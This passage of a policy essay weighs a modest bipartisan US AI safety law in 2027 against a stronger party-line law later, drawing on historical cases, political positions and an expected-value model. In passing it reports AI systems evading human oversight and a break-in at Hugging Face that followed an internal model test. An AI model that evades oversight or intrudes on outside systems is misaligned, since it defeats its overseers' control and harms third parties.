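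Trump has done more through a clause in the law itself, which lets a president exempt plants from limits on toxic pollution if the technology to comply is unavailable and national security requires it. No president had used the clause before 2025, when Trump used it seven times, according to NRDC's *A Free Pass to Polluters*. One proclamation covered 68 coal plants. Records the Environmental Defense Fund obtained indicate that some plants had not asked for an exemption or had said they could comply (*Trump Administration Handed Out Sweeping Free Passes to Pollute*, 2026). Both groups oppose the exemptions, while the EPA defends them as a way to keep electricity reliable and affordable. Twelve environmental groups have sued, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Air Alliance Houston v. Trump* lists the case as ongoing. An AI law with a loosely worded national security waiver would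 be open to the same use.

### Why both parties abandoned No Child Left Behind

Voters had long trusted Democrats more on education, but George W. Bush made it a theme of his 2000 campaign. As president, he worked on the No Child Left Behind Act with two leading Democrats, Edward Kennedy and George Miller, and two Republicans, John Boehner and Judd Gregg, who negotiated much of the bill in private. Republicans got tests with consequences for schools that failed, while Democrats got the promise of more money and a requirement to report results separately for poor, minority and disabled students.

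The law was strict on paper. States had to test students in reading and math every year from third to eighth grade. Every group of students in every school had to meet rising targets, and all students had to be "proficient" by 2014. Schools that kept missing the targets had to offer transfers, pay for tutoring and eventually replace staff or reorganize.

But each state chose its own tests and decided what counted as proficient. The National Center for Education Statistics found that 15 states lowered their standards in at least one grade or subject between 2005 and 2007. The target of 100% proficiency was also impossible, since one small group of students could make a school fail. By 2011 nearly half of all public schools were missing their targets.

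The agreement broke down on both sides. Democrats complained that Congress had authorized $25 billion for the main program in 2007 but provided about half. Teachers' unions disliked the penalties, while conservatives objected to the federal government judging local schools. Congress was due to renew the law in 2007 but could not agree on how, so an unreachable goal stayed in force. Starting in 2011, President Obama excused more than 40 states from the goal if they adopted policies he favored, such as judging teachers partly by test scores. This gave both parties a new reason to replace the law.

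The Every Student Succeeds Act passed in December 2015 by 359 to 64 in the House and 85 to 12 in the Senate. It kept the annual tests and the separate reporting, but states now decide most of what happens to a struggling school. Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob compared states that already had systems like the original law's with states that had to create them, and found that the law raised fourth-graders' math scores but not their reading scores.

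Leaders in 2001 agreed on a goal and put off the argument about what meeting it would take. Leaders today could easily do the same with an AI law that required companies to make their models "safe" by a certain year but let each company decide what "safe" means.

### The TikTok law

Members of both parties feared that the Chinese government could use TikTok to collect Americans' data or influence what they watched. After closed briefings from security officials, the House passed a bill in March 2024, eight days after its introduction. Republicans voted 197 to 15 for it and Democrats 155 to 50, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *Wednesday, March 13th, 2024* (2024). Congress enacted a revised version in April as part of a foreign aid package, so the final votes measure support for the whole package.

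By law, TikTok's owner, ByteDance, had until January 19, 2025, to sell the app's American business. After that, app stores and hosting companies that kept serving TikTok risked enormous fines. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law two days before the deadline.

The president could grant one extension of 90 days, and only if a sale was well under way. On January 20 Trump instead ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law. He renewed the order in April, in June and twice in September, according to the last renewal, the Trump administration's *Executive Order 14352* (2025). Attorney General Pam Bondi sent letters telling Apple, Google and other companies that they had broken no law, and in some of them she permanently gave up the government's claims against the companies. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok*, points out that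 the letters rest on a supposed presidential power to set aside a law that interferes with foreign policy. He calls this a veto after the fact and doubts that the promises would bind a later administration.

The sale closed on January 22, 2026. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi firm MGX together own 45% of the new company, affiliates of ByteDance's existing investors own nearly a third, and ByteDance keeps just under 20%, according to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026). The new company licenses ByteDance's recommendation algorithm and retrains it on American data.

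The law therefore had some effect, since ByteDance gave up most of the business. But the law also forbids ByteDance and the new company to cooperate on the algorithm, and a license looks a lot like cooperation. Trump concluded in his order that the new company's control of the algorithm satisfied the law. Two investors in rival companies sued in March 2026 over the delays and the sale. The administration argues that they sued too late and suffered no injury themselves. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump*.

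The law had few defenders outside Washington. In Pew Research Center polls, support for a TikTok ban fell from 50% in March 2023 to 32% in the summer of 2024. Even Schumer, who had brought the package to a vote, said in January 2025 that TikTok needed more time. Neither party had campaigned on the law, so neither had much to lose when Trump ignored it.

### Does business win when voters look away?

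Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) argues that business usually gets its way on issues voters ignore. Politicians gain little by mastering these issues, so they defer to the people who know them best, who are often the managers of the companies concerned. Managers also get seats on the committees that draft the rules, and they help shape how reporters explain them. These advantages shrink when voters start to care, because a politician can then win votes by opposing business.

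Culpepper's main evidence comes from the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. He used newspaper coverage to measure public attention, which was mostly low. Managers generally got what they wanted whether the left or the right governed, though what they wanted differed by country. French managers gave up the web of mutual shareholdings that had protected their companies, while Dutch managers kept their takeover defenses. In Japan, a hostile bid in 2005 alarmed big companies, and an official study group that included business representatives soon approved new defenses. But executive pay made the public angry, politicians intervened, and managers had less control over the result.

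The theory may not transfer neatly to American regulation, because takeover rules are unusually technical and few voters feel harmed by them. Press coverage is also an imperfect measure, since reporters may start covering an issue because business is already losing. For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington, most of which got little coverage, and found that the richer side was only slightly more likely to win. Policy usually stayed the same, which still suits an industry that wants no regulation. Culpepper's theory gets more direct support from the finding that donors have more influence over House votes when other news distracts the public. But the 2009 climate bill failed despite getting plenty of attention.

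AI safety fits the part of his theory about expertise especially well. The companies know far more about their models than any senator does, so senators negotiating in private would rely heavily on what the companies chose to explain.

### What legislators can do in private

Sarah Binder and Frances Lee, in a 2013 essay on making deals in Congress, defend closed-door negotiation. In private, a legislator can suggest a concession without being accused of surrender, and each side can learn which parts of a bill matter most to the other. Cameras encourage legislators to make speeches to their supporters. The 1990 talks support this argument, because the strong committee bill probably lacked the votes and the negotiated one passed easily.

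Private talks also leave more room for technical advice. Permit trading was an economists' idea that many environmentalists distrusted because it seemed to sell a right to pollute. The government in 1990 did not depend on power companies for its facts, because EPA staff had spent more than five years planning and groups such as the Environmental Defense Fund contributed ideas. Negotiators on an AI bill would need a similar source of advice, which is a reason to fund the federal testing center before writing the rules.

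The senators in 1990 also knew their votes would be public and that environmental groups would score them. Businesses had to bargain over a law that voters already expected. Schumer's AI forums were just as private, but no comparable group of voters was waiting for a bill.

### Does agreement make a law last?

Bipartisan consensus may only be a sign that few people object to a law. Nobody is likely to spend years trying to repeal a ban on plastic microbeads, so such laws would last however Congress had passed them. A lack of opposition can't fully explain why the Clean Air Act has lasted, because it imposed large costs on powerful industries and has survived several attempts to weaken it.

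But as with the Affordable Care Act, some provisions lasted and others passed by the same vote did not. The national limits on air pollution and the annual school tests survived, while the commuting rule ended after five years and the school penalties were also dropped. The provisions that did not last had put visible burdens on people in almost every district.

Passing a law with support from both parties probably protects it somewhat, because fewer politicians hold a grudge against it. Two Republican presidents signed the main clean air laws, which made it harder for later Republicans to dismiss them as a Democratic project. This protection fades as the politicians who backed the law leave office, and it has never done much to stop a president from not enforcing a law.

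### When leaders agree on strong rules

The two clean air laws suggest that leaders accept strong rules when voters already want action and both parties expect to be blamed for doing nothing. Both times, the president also wanted a bill, though Nixon wanted a milder one. Trump opposes binding AI rules, so they will lack presidential support until 2029, although a frightened public could change his mind.

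Without that pressure, the easiest agreement is one that organized interests on both sides can support. In December 2026 Congress sent Trump a bill to speed up permits for energy projects, after votes of 62 to 33 in the Senate and 249 to 176 in the House, with 46 House Democrats in favor. Unions, clean energy companies and fossil fuel groups backed it, while many environmental groups and Native American tribes opposed it, according to CBS News' *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump*. The bill also makes data centers pay for the new power plants and lines they need. So Congress can still pass a bipartisan bill that affects the AI industry, at least when the industry gets something in return. A bill that imposed audits would offer companies much less, unless it also preempted state laws, as many of them want.

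A strongly worded law can also go unenforced if only one official can enforce it. The Clean Air Act lets citizens sue when the government does nothing, but only the attorney general can enforce the TikTok law. If Congress passed a law in 2027 requiring AI audits and enforced it the same way as the TikTok law, Trump's attorney general could tell the companies to ignore the requirement.

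## Is a modest bipartisan AI law now worth more than a strong party-line law later?

A modest bipartisan AI law in 2027 is probably worth taking if Congress can pass one, as long as it leaves stricter state laws in force and someone besides the Trump administration can enforce it. Based on invented but reasonable numbers, trying for that law is worth about as much over ten years as waiting for a strong party-line law in 2029. Democrats can also try for both, so the choice depends largely on how passing the first law would affect the chances of passing the second.

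### What Democrats disagree about

Trahan wants Congress to act on catastrophic risk now. She argues that Congress can't wait until after the next election to address the dangers, and that the next president will inherit whatever it has built by then. One danger she names is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable AI systems. Even Ted Cruz, the Republican who wrote the 2025 pause on state AI laws, sounds open to a deal. He hopes the parties will find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*.

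Greg Casar's plan to send Trump a bold bill every week assumes that most will become law only after Trump leaves. "We have to show people what we're for when Trump doesn't matter anymore," he told reporters, according to Truthdig. His examples were bans on price gouging and on stock trading by members of Congress. But Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that he has also said House Democrats must make protecting Americans from "AI billionaires" a top priority.

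Truthdig cites a poll in which about three in four Democrats and Democratic-leaning independents wanted Congress to pass priority bills even if Trump was likely to veto them. Truthdig also suggests that the 2028 election could give Democrats a filibuster-proof Senate majority, which would take four more seats. An audit law could then pass without Republican votes, but only if every Democrat supported it.

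Brian Schatz thinks Democrats should not waste energy on "aspirational" bills that Trump is "guaranteed to veto". He was talking about legislation in general, but he does want an AI law. He, Mark Warner and Andy Kim back a bill to create a permanent AI safety board in the Commerce Department, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid*. His objection is strongest when a doomed bill would take time senators could spend negotiating one that might pass.

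Wiblin wants Congress to start with measures that both parties already like, such as requiring companies to protect their model weights (the files that make up a trained model) from Chinese theft and tightening controls on chip exports. He is less sure that whistleblower protections, incident reports and kill switches have enough support. Trump doesn't have to change his mind for Congress to pass these measures, for committees to question AI executives under oath, or for the Senate to reject nominees whose views on AI it dislikes.

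But Wiblin doesn't think these steps are enough. He wants to slow AI development while models are near human ability, so that companies have time to test them, and he fears that a bill weakened enough to survive a veto would not do that. He guesses that a stronger law will take another shock. The most recent shocks were the Hugging Face break-in and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned in September 2026 that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Wiblin wants experts to draft excellent legislation now, because after a disaster many lawmakers new to the subject would be rushing to act under pressure from a furious public. Drafting takes few resources and would help under any of these strategies.

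In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) questions whether Democrats have to choose between a modest law now and a strong one later. Writing the morning after the election, he predicted that a bill stronger than the original FRONTIER Act would pass in the first few months of 2027 and would include mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful models. He expected the scale of the Republicans' defeat to embolden them to defy Trump, and AI companies to soften their opposition as they prepared for a Democratic president. He also thought Trump might blame his advisers for the loss and sign a bill he would once have rejected.

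That prediction looks optimistic. A popular bipartisan bill can still fail to get Trump's signature, as a housing bill did, according to The New Republic's *The TNR Blue Book*. And if Curry and Lee are right that a majority can rarely win over only the few opponents it needs, Democrats will have to bargain with many Republicans at once. Government approval of models would probably be one of their first concessions.

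Still, refusing a deal has worked for Democrats before. Earlier in 2026 they signaled strong opposition to a draft called the Great American AI Act, partly to avoid giving Republicans a win before the midterms, according to Hashim's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. That draft included a three-year freeze on state AI laws, while Trahan's latest version of the FRONTIER Act would let stricter state laws stand. But a landslide improved the Democrats' bargaining position, and they can't count on another one.

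### Republicans for and against safety rules

Nathaniel Moran, a Republican representative from Texas, has introduced a bill that would make developers of the most advanced models report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the secretary of commerce. He argues in *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act* that AI systems are learning to evade human oversight while the government has no formal way to find out when something goes wrong. A Republican can accept this argument without wanting to slow the industry down, since a government that hopes to win a race with China also needs to know when its companies lose control of a model.

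Jay Obernolte argues that companies need one set of national rules. In *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, he writes that Congress "can't afford to wait". In Route Fifty's *AI moratorium was never a ‘long-term solution,’ lawmaker says* (2026), he says Washington should "go first" and decide which subjects belong to the states. Republicans may therefore support an early law only if it preempts state laws.

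Republican voters in Utah clearly didn't punish Doug Fiefia much for his AI safety bill, which the White House opposed. The bill passed a state House committee without dissent and then died in the state Senate. In June Fiefia challenged a sitting state senator in the Republican primary and won with 69.5% of the vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). One primary can't show that voters rewarded him for the bill.

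Opponents of new rules mostly point to China. In *Trump sees the China threat*, Babin (2026) says winning the race depends on "smart policy, not government control". According to Talking Points Memo's *Trump and His Adviser Describe Criticism of AI as a Shadowy Plot*, David Sacks, who chairs Trump's council of science advisers, called Coxon's warnings "a well-orchestrated media op" meant to prepare the public for a government takeover of AI.

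*Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, makes a more careful argument. It observes that AI disinformation did not disrupt the 2024 and 2026 elections, though many people expected it to. Cato would rather leave such problems to platforms and users than to the government. A law passed in 2023 to stop election disinformation might have burdened companies for little benefit. But the mistaken forecasts were about disinformation, so they are weak evidence about whether companies can control their most capable models.

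Trahan answers the argument about China by pointing out that California has a safety law and is still home to many leading AI companies. That is good evidence that companies can operate under disclosure rules, but it doesn't show what would happen if they needed permission to release a model. If strong rules did drive research abroad, a modest law would be the safer start, because Congress could see its effects before adding to it.

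### A worked comparison

A simple model makes the choice easier to examine. It scores each strategy by multiplying three things:

value = chance of passage × strength × expected years in force

Strength runs from 0, for a law that changes nothing, to 1, for the strictest law under discussion. All the inputs here are invented.

| Input | Bipartisan law, 2027 | Party-line law, 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of passage | 0.5 | 0.35 |
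| Strength | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Yearly hazard of repeal | 3% | 10% |

The later law's 35% chance of passing has to account for the chance that a Democrat wins the presidency. If a Democrat has a 60% chance of winning, the law would need about a 58% chance of passing after the win to reach 35% overall.

A law that could be repealed at any time is expected to stay in force for (1 − e^(−hT)) / h years, where h is the yearly hazard of repeal and T is the number of years from passage to the end of the period. Over the ten years from the start of 2027, T is ten for the early law and eight for the later one.

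- For the early law, (1 − e^(−0.3)) / 0.03 is 8.64 years. Multiplying by 0.5 and 0.4 gives about 1.73.
- For the later law, (1 − e^(−0.8)) / 0.10 is 5.51 years. Multiplying by 0.35 and 0.9 also gives about 1.73.

Each strategy is therefore worth as much as having the strictest law for certain for about 21 months. Over four years, the early law is worth more, 0.75 years to 0.57, because the later law is not yet in force for half the period. The early law is also worth more over twenty years, 3.01 years to 2.63, because it is less likely to be repealed. With these inputs, the later law is worth more only over periods of about eight to eleven years, and then by less than 1%.

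Small changes to the inputs break the tie. The table changes one at a time and gives the scores over ten years.

| Change | Early law | Later law |
|---|---|---|
| Early law's chance falls to 0.3 | 1.04 | 1.73 |
| Early law's strength rises to 0.5 | 2.16 | 1.73 |
| Later law's chance falls to 0.25 | 1.73 | 1.24 |
| Later law's strength falls to 0.6 | 1.73 | 1.16 |
| Later law's hazard falls to 3% | 1.73 | 2.24 |
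| Later law's hazard rises to 20% | 1.73 | 1.26 |

The answer depends heavily on how likely each law is to be repealed, which is hard to estimate because researchers have not established how much a bipartisan vote protects a law. Someone who thinks party-line laws last just as long should prefer to wait. But the later law might not be strong, because Democrats would have to agree on it and majority parties usually give up contentious provisions before passage.

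Hashim's prediction also looks better in this model than it did at first. If his 2027 bill had a strength of 0.8 and the same 3% hazard as the modest law, it would need only a 25% chance of passage to be worth as much as either of the other two strategies. Democrats could reasonably open negotiations with a strong bill even if they expected to end up with a weaker one.

### How an early law could change a later one

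The model treats the two laws as independent, but passing the first would change the odds of passing the second. It might raise them, because incident reports could give Congress evidence of what goes wrong, and auditors would learn how to inspect AI systems before officials had the power to halt them. An early law could also lower the odds, because members of Congress could say they had already dealt with AI.

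Even if the early law would completely block a stronger one, that might not be a good reason to refuse it. If a modest bill is about to pass, its chance is close to 1 instead of 0.5, and its ten-year value is about 3.46. The stronger law hoped for in 2029 is still worth 1.73. To justify voting no to keep that law possible, a Democrat would need to think it had about a 70% chance of passing. Labor's allies turned down a compromise on Taft-Hartley in 1949 and, in Caughey's view, never had as good a chance again.

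Preemption is a better reason to refuse. The score of 0.4 applies only if a federal law would add to existing state laws, but Section 9(b) of the original FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own duties on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast. Suppose state laws already do as much good as a national law with a strength of 0.25. A federal law that replaced them would then add only 0.15, and trying for it would be worth 0.65 instead of 1.73. In *A deal not worth making*, Hashim suggested a narrower trade: Congress would preempt state rules only on the safety subjects that the federal law covered. Even that would be a bad trade if the federal rules were weaker than the state rules or went unenforced.

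Strength is also a crude measure. A reporting law might score 0.4 because it does many useful things, yet do nothing to stop a disaster that only a shutdown power could prevent. In that case the model overstates the early law's value.

Some years are also more dangerous than others. Wiblin thinks companies could fully automate AI research as soon as 2027. If each of the first two years counted three times as much as a later year, the early law's ten-year score would rise to about 2.50, while the later law's would stay at 1.73. This is a strong argument for acting early, but only if the modest law would reduce the danger in those years.

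### What would hold an AI law in place

An AI safety law would not have defenders like the millions of people who get insurance through the Affordable Care Act, so it would need other support. The kind of support would depend on whether the law dealt with audits, liability or licensing. The entries below are judgments, since Congress has not passed any of these three types of law.

| Support | Audits | Liability | Licensing |
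|---|---|---|---|
| Beneficiaries who know they benefit | Auditing firms | Injured people and their lawyers | Companies that already have licenses |
| Companies that have paid to comply | Many large developers | Some, through insurance and contracts | A few of the largest |
| State laws | Illinois requires audits | State injury law | Little to build on |
| Funded agency | Needed for standards | Not needed | Essential |
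| Private enforcement | Only if Congress allows it | Built in | Only if Congress allows it |

Companies are already spending money on some of this. National Law Review advises them to keep working to comply with state laws, catalog their safety incidents, and align their testing and audits with federal standards that are still voluntary. A company that had done so would lose less from a federal audit law. The industry is also already split over regulation. According to The New Republic, Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, which campaigns for regulation, while OpenAI's president and several investors fund its main opponent, Leading the Future. An audit law would therefore have at least one wealthy supporter in the industry as well as wealthy opponents.

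State laws keep audits in place if Congress repeals a federal requirement, since developers would still have to meet the one in Illinois. *AI fears, profits play yin-yang roles in CA* (Walters, 2026) reports that Gavin Newsom has said he is willing to call a special session of the California legislature on AI. But it also describes how heavily California's budget relies on taxes from people the AI boom has made rich. If the boom ended, the state would face severe shortfalls, so its politicians have a reason to avoid rules that might frighten investors.

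The federal testing center is a weaker support. It began as the U.S. AI Safety Institute and has since been renamed twice. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and Congress is likely to ask how recent leadership and staff changes have affected its capacity and independence, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026). If the center lost its staff, audits could continue for a while under old standards, but a licensing system would be disrupted much more because somebody has to decide on each application.

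Of the policy options, liability depends least on any agency. Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would let people sue a developer when its AI system caused harm by doing something that would be illegal for a person to do, and it would leave state law in place. Chris Van Hollen wants liability to extend to risks from models that companies use only internally, which would cover tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Josh Hawley's interest in liability suggests that some Republicans might support such a law.

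But a right to sue helps only after someone has been hurt. The fear of paying damages may make a company more careful, but once a disaster would cost more than the company owns, the threat of higher damages would not make it any more careful. Victims would also have to prove what a model did and why, mostly from the company's own records. Liability would work better with an audit law that made companies keep those records.

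Licensing could do the most to prevent a disaster, since a company would have to prove its model was safe enough before releasing it. The Big Picture's *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* (2026) reports that Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wants a federal agency like those that regulate nuclear power and aviation, with criminal penalties for releasing an uncertified model. But licensing has the weakest support of the three, and even Democrats disagree about it. Licensed companies would defend the system mainly because it kept competitors out, which is JD Vance's objection.

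### If the administration won't enforce the law

A law passed in 2027 could have little effect for two years under Trump. In the model, removing those two years cuts the early law's ten-year score from 1.73 to 1.34. It also reverses the four-year result, because the early law's score falls from 0.75 to 0.37 while the later law's stays at 0.57. The later law faces a similar risk, since a Republican who won in 2032 could stop enforcing it.

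How much an administration could weaken the rules would depend on their design. Under an audit law, it could leave the standards unwritten or ignore companies that failed to report. Under a licensing law, doing nothing might stop companies from releasing models, because they would need permission that nobody was giving. But a president who favored the industry could have officials approve every application, or tell prosecutors to ignore companies that released models without a license. A liability law would still work, because injured people could sue without the administration's permission.

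Congress could reduce the danger by letting state attorneys general enforce federal audit rules. Private citizens might have more trouble enforcing them, since federal courts usually require plaintiffs to show an injury, and a missing audit report may not have injured anyone yet. A state could avoid this problem by suing under its own audit law in its own courts, unless federal law had preempted that law.

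Preemption and non-enforcement would be worst together. If the 2027 law cancelled the audit rules in Illinois and Trump then didn't enforce the federal ones, companies would face fewer enforceable duties than they do now. Trahan's version avoids this by letting stricter state laws stand, so that clause matters more than several of the new federal powers she wants to add.

Congress also has some power to act before there is a different president. House Democrats have asked five AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to National Law Review. From January their committees can issue subpoenas if the companies refuse, although Trump's Justice Department would decide whether to prosecute anyone who ignored one.
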